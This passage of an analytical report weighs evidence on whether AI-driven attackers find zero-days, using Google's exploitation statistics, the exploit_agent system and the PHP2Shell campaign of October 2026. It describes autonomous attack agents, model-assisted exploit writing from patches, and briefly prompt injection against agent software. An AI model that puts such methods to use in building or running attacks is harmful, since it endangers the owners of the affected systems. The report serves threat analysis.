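The exploit may never have worked against a real target. Google thinks its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it. The flaw was new, but it came from misplaced trust, which is an old kind of mistake, so the case doesn't disprove the claim that AI has found no new kind of weakness.

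Google also described state-linked groups using models for vulnerability research. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known, catalogued flaws and test exploits for them. A group that Google tracks as UNC2814 looked for new flaws in the software of routers and other devices. Some attackers experimented with using more than 85,000 cases from a Chinese bug-reporting platform, dated 2010 to 2016, to help a model recognise similar mistakes in other code. If that works, they would be using knowledge of old flaws to find new ones. Google did not report that any of this state-linked research had produced a zero-day.

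### How much of the rise in zero-days comes from attackers' AI?

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, according to Otto, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. There is little evidence that attackers' AI is finding them.

The figures for other months come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes its conclusion that attackers were quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reports that 43 of the 2025 zero-days, or 48 percent, affected business technology, which implies a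 total of about 90. With these numbers, we can roughly split the exploited vulnerabilities into zero-days and n-days.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | about 7.5 | about 11 | about 3.5 |
| N-days | about 3 | about 6.5 | about 3.5 |
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7 |

If Google's totals include all of its zero-days, n-days roughly doubled, while zero-days rose by nearly half. On these rounded figures, the two contributed about equally to the growth, but *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers think n-days account for most of it.

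August may also account for much of the rise in zero-days. If the 2026 average of 11 includes August's 22, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, not far above the 2025 rate. But Otto's wording suggests the average might exclude August, in which case the increase before August was larger. One month is a small sample, especially since zero-days can come in groups, as when an attacker uses several in one campaign.

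Even if attackers' AI caused the entire increase over 2025, it would account for about 28 of the roughly 88 zero-days from January to August. The number could be higher, because AI could also have found flaws that people would otherwise have found, which wouldn't change the total. But very few of these zero-days have direct evidence of attackers' AI. The exploit that Google reported in May might not be in the count, because the criminals may never have used it.

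Defenders' AI could have raised the count in two ways. It may help them notice attacks they would previously have missed. It also finds many more flaws, each of which stays open while the vendor prepares a patch. If the details leak during that time, attackers can exploit a zero-day they did not discover themselves.

The evidence is much clearer that AI is finding unknown flaws for defenders. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered could let an attacker run code on a system remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google rated 39 percent of the suspected AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69 percent of the rest.

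Researchers tend to point AI at important software, so the serious flaws it finds don't necessarily show that it is better at finding them. Google also rates only about 3 percent of flaws in each group above medium risk. AI has probably found more flaws than the data shows, because the public catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws without listing them.

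The defenders' results show that AI can find zero-days, so a lack of them in agents' attacks is not due to a general inability. Attackers could do the same kind of research with similar models, but defenders often have advantages that attackers don't, such as access to private code, the strongest models and people who can check the results.

### New exploits for patched flaws

In the middle case between a secret flaw and a published attack, the vendor has released a patch but nobody has published a working exploit. An agent that writes that exploit, as the exploit_agent system did, has made something new, even though the vendor has already revealed where the flaw is.

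Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to write exploits for vulnerabilities that have already been patched than to search for zero-days. Attackers can give a model the patch, the vendor's announcement and any demonstration code researchers have published, which together narrow the search to a small part of the program. If the demonstration code already works, though, the attacker's exploit is mostly a copy of it.

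Such attacks can exploit flaws that defenders' AI found. Hacktron's AI research agent, for example, discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Within four days of the flaw's public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and by the seventh day five more groups were doing so. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that use a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

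The AI found a new flaw, but it was already known by the time Google saw the attacks. Neither Greig nor Markovic says whether the attackers used AI to write their exploits, and long before agents existed, people were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days. The case does show that attackers can benefit from AI's discoveries without using AI themselves.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest recent test involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 that nobody could exploit. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits and privately told the foundation that maintains PHP. The foundation released patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 21 October.

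*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the maintainers had long known about one of the bugs. The 2026 discovery was therefore that attackers could exploit the bugs, not that they existed. An attacker who used them before 21 October would still have been using a zero-day, because no patch was available.

Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws before they became public, so the attacker can't have worked from the public patch. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. The attacker could also have worked from an early copy of the patch, because the foundation had arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes first.

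Attempts multiplied once the details were public. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) found that people were already posting supposed exploits of varying effectiveness on 21 October. Hundreds more followed within days, which Otto reports were mostly useless and probably AI-generated.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of these addresses, 171 had moved from probing to sending code. But SC Media UK found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Unit 42 had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

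Evidence of real attacks appeared later that week. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Dream, the company that analysed the Taiwan attack, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into servers with links to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of servers at 25. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that attackers had taken over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but had not compromised any site that used WordPress, a popular program for building websites.

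| Target | Result reported by the end of October | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's decoy servers | 35 successful exploitations, on a set-up that made the attack easier | SC Media UK |
| Targets in GreyNoise's count | At least six successful exploitations | Greig |
| Servers in the suspected Chinese campaign | Full control of 25 | The Hacker News |
| WordPress sites | No compromises | Arghire |
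| Websites in general | No wave of mass break-ins | Whittaker |

The attackers in the Chinese campaign had adapted their exploit to particular versions of one company's firewall. The exploit only let them run commands, so they needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to gain full control. Firewalls of the same model are probably much more alike than websites that run PHP, which are configured in many different ways. This may be why an adapted exploit worked on the firewalls when hundreds of general ones failed on websites.

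The Hacker News calls the attack chain "AI-assisted", which leaves unclear how much of it a model wrote. Dream is again the main source for the campaign, although it recovered the exploit itself and logs of its use. A few dozen cases are confirmed among the 22.6 million exposed systems that Arghire says the flaws could affect, which is hard to reconcile with Ferreira's early November headline that the exploit "ravages servers".

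According to an account in SC Media UK, the security company Trail of Bits did build a reliable exploit that worked on standard configurations of PHP, but did not release it. Hundreds of bad exploits are a poor guide to the danger, because one good one would be enough if its author shared it. Whittaker thinks mass attacks were prevented partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and partly because patches were distributed early. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

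So AI made it easy for most attackers to produce something that looked like an exploit, but not a working one. It probably did help skilled people. Calif turned bugs that others had dismissed into working attacks, which is a stronger result than copying a published exploit but a weaker one than finding an unknown flaw.

### How few recorded flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws. According to Markovic, Google saw attacks on 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Greig reports that the public catalogue had gained more than 67,000 flaws by late September, and that experts expected about 96,000 by the end of the year.

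Google's figure covers only observed attacks, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, most flaws that AI finds probably never appear in a known attack.

Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays small, the number they exploit could rise, because the number of recorded flaws is growing so fast. For example, 0.23 percent of 96,000 flaws would be about 220, compared with the 127 exploited flaws that Google counted in 2025.

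Google's percentage leaves out guessed passwords and badly configured login pages, the weaknesses that mattered most in Taiwan, because they aren't in the catalogue. It also doesn't show whether attackers wrote a new exploit or copied an old one.

### Which version of the claim survives?

| Version | Where it still holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No new kind of weakness | The documented attacks up to early December 2026 | No clear counterexample |
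| No zero-day | The agent in the Unit 42 case in May, the Taiwan attack in July (in the usual sense of the term) and exploit_agent as Google described it in November | Probably the criminals in Google's May report; certainly AI that researchers use |
| No new exploit | The agent in the Unit 42 case; probably most of the Taiwan attack | exploit_agent; Calif's research on PHP |

The claim that agents don't invent new kinds of weakness is the safest but also the least informative, because human attackers rarely do either. The closest exception is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Markovic reports that attackers use it against software for running agents. But people discovered prompt injection, and it is new only because AI systems are a new target.

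"No new exploit" is a fair description of the agent in the Unit 42 case, which relied on published attack code, but it isn't true of all agents, since exploit_agent was built to write its own exploits.

In the main cases up to November 2026, agents that attacked largely on their own used known flaws, misconfigurations or weak passwords rather than zero-days. This isn't true of everyone who attacks with help from AI, since the criminals in Google's May report had a zero-day that a model probably helped them find.

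Even the narrower claim may depend on which attackers get caught. Investigators know most about the Taiwan attack, the Unit 42 case and exploit_agent because the operators left servers open. An operator with a valuable zero-day has more reason to be careful, because the vendor will patch the flaw once somebody notices it. The operators in the Taiwan attack also used open-source models, which were months behind the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. The public record is therefore probably better evidence of what careless operators with weaker models do than of what the most capable attackers can do.
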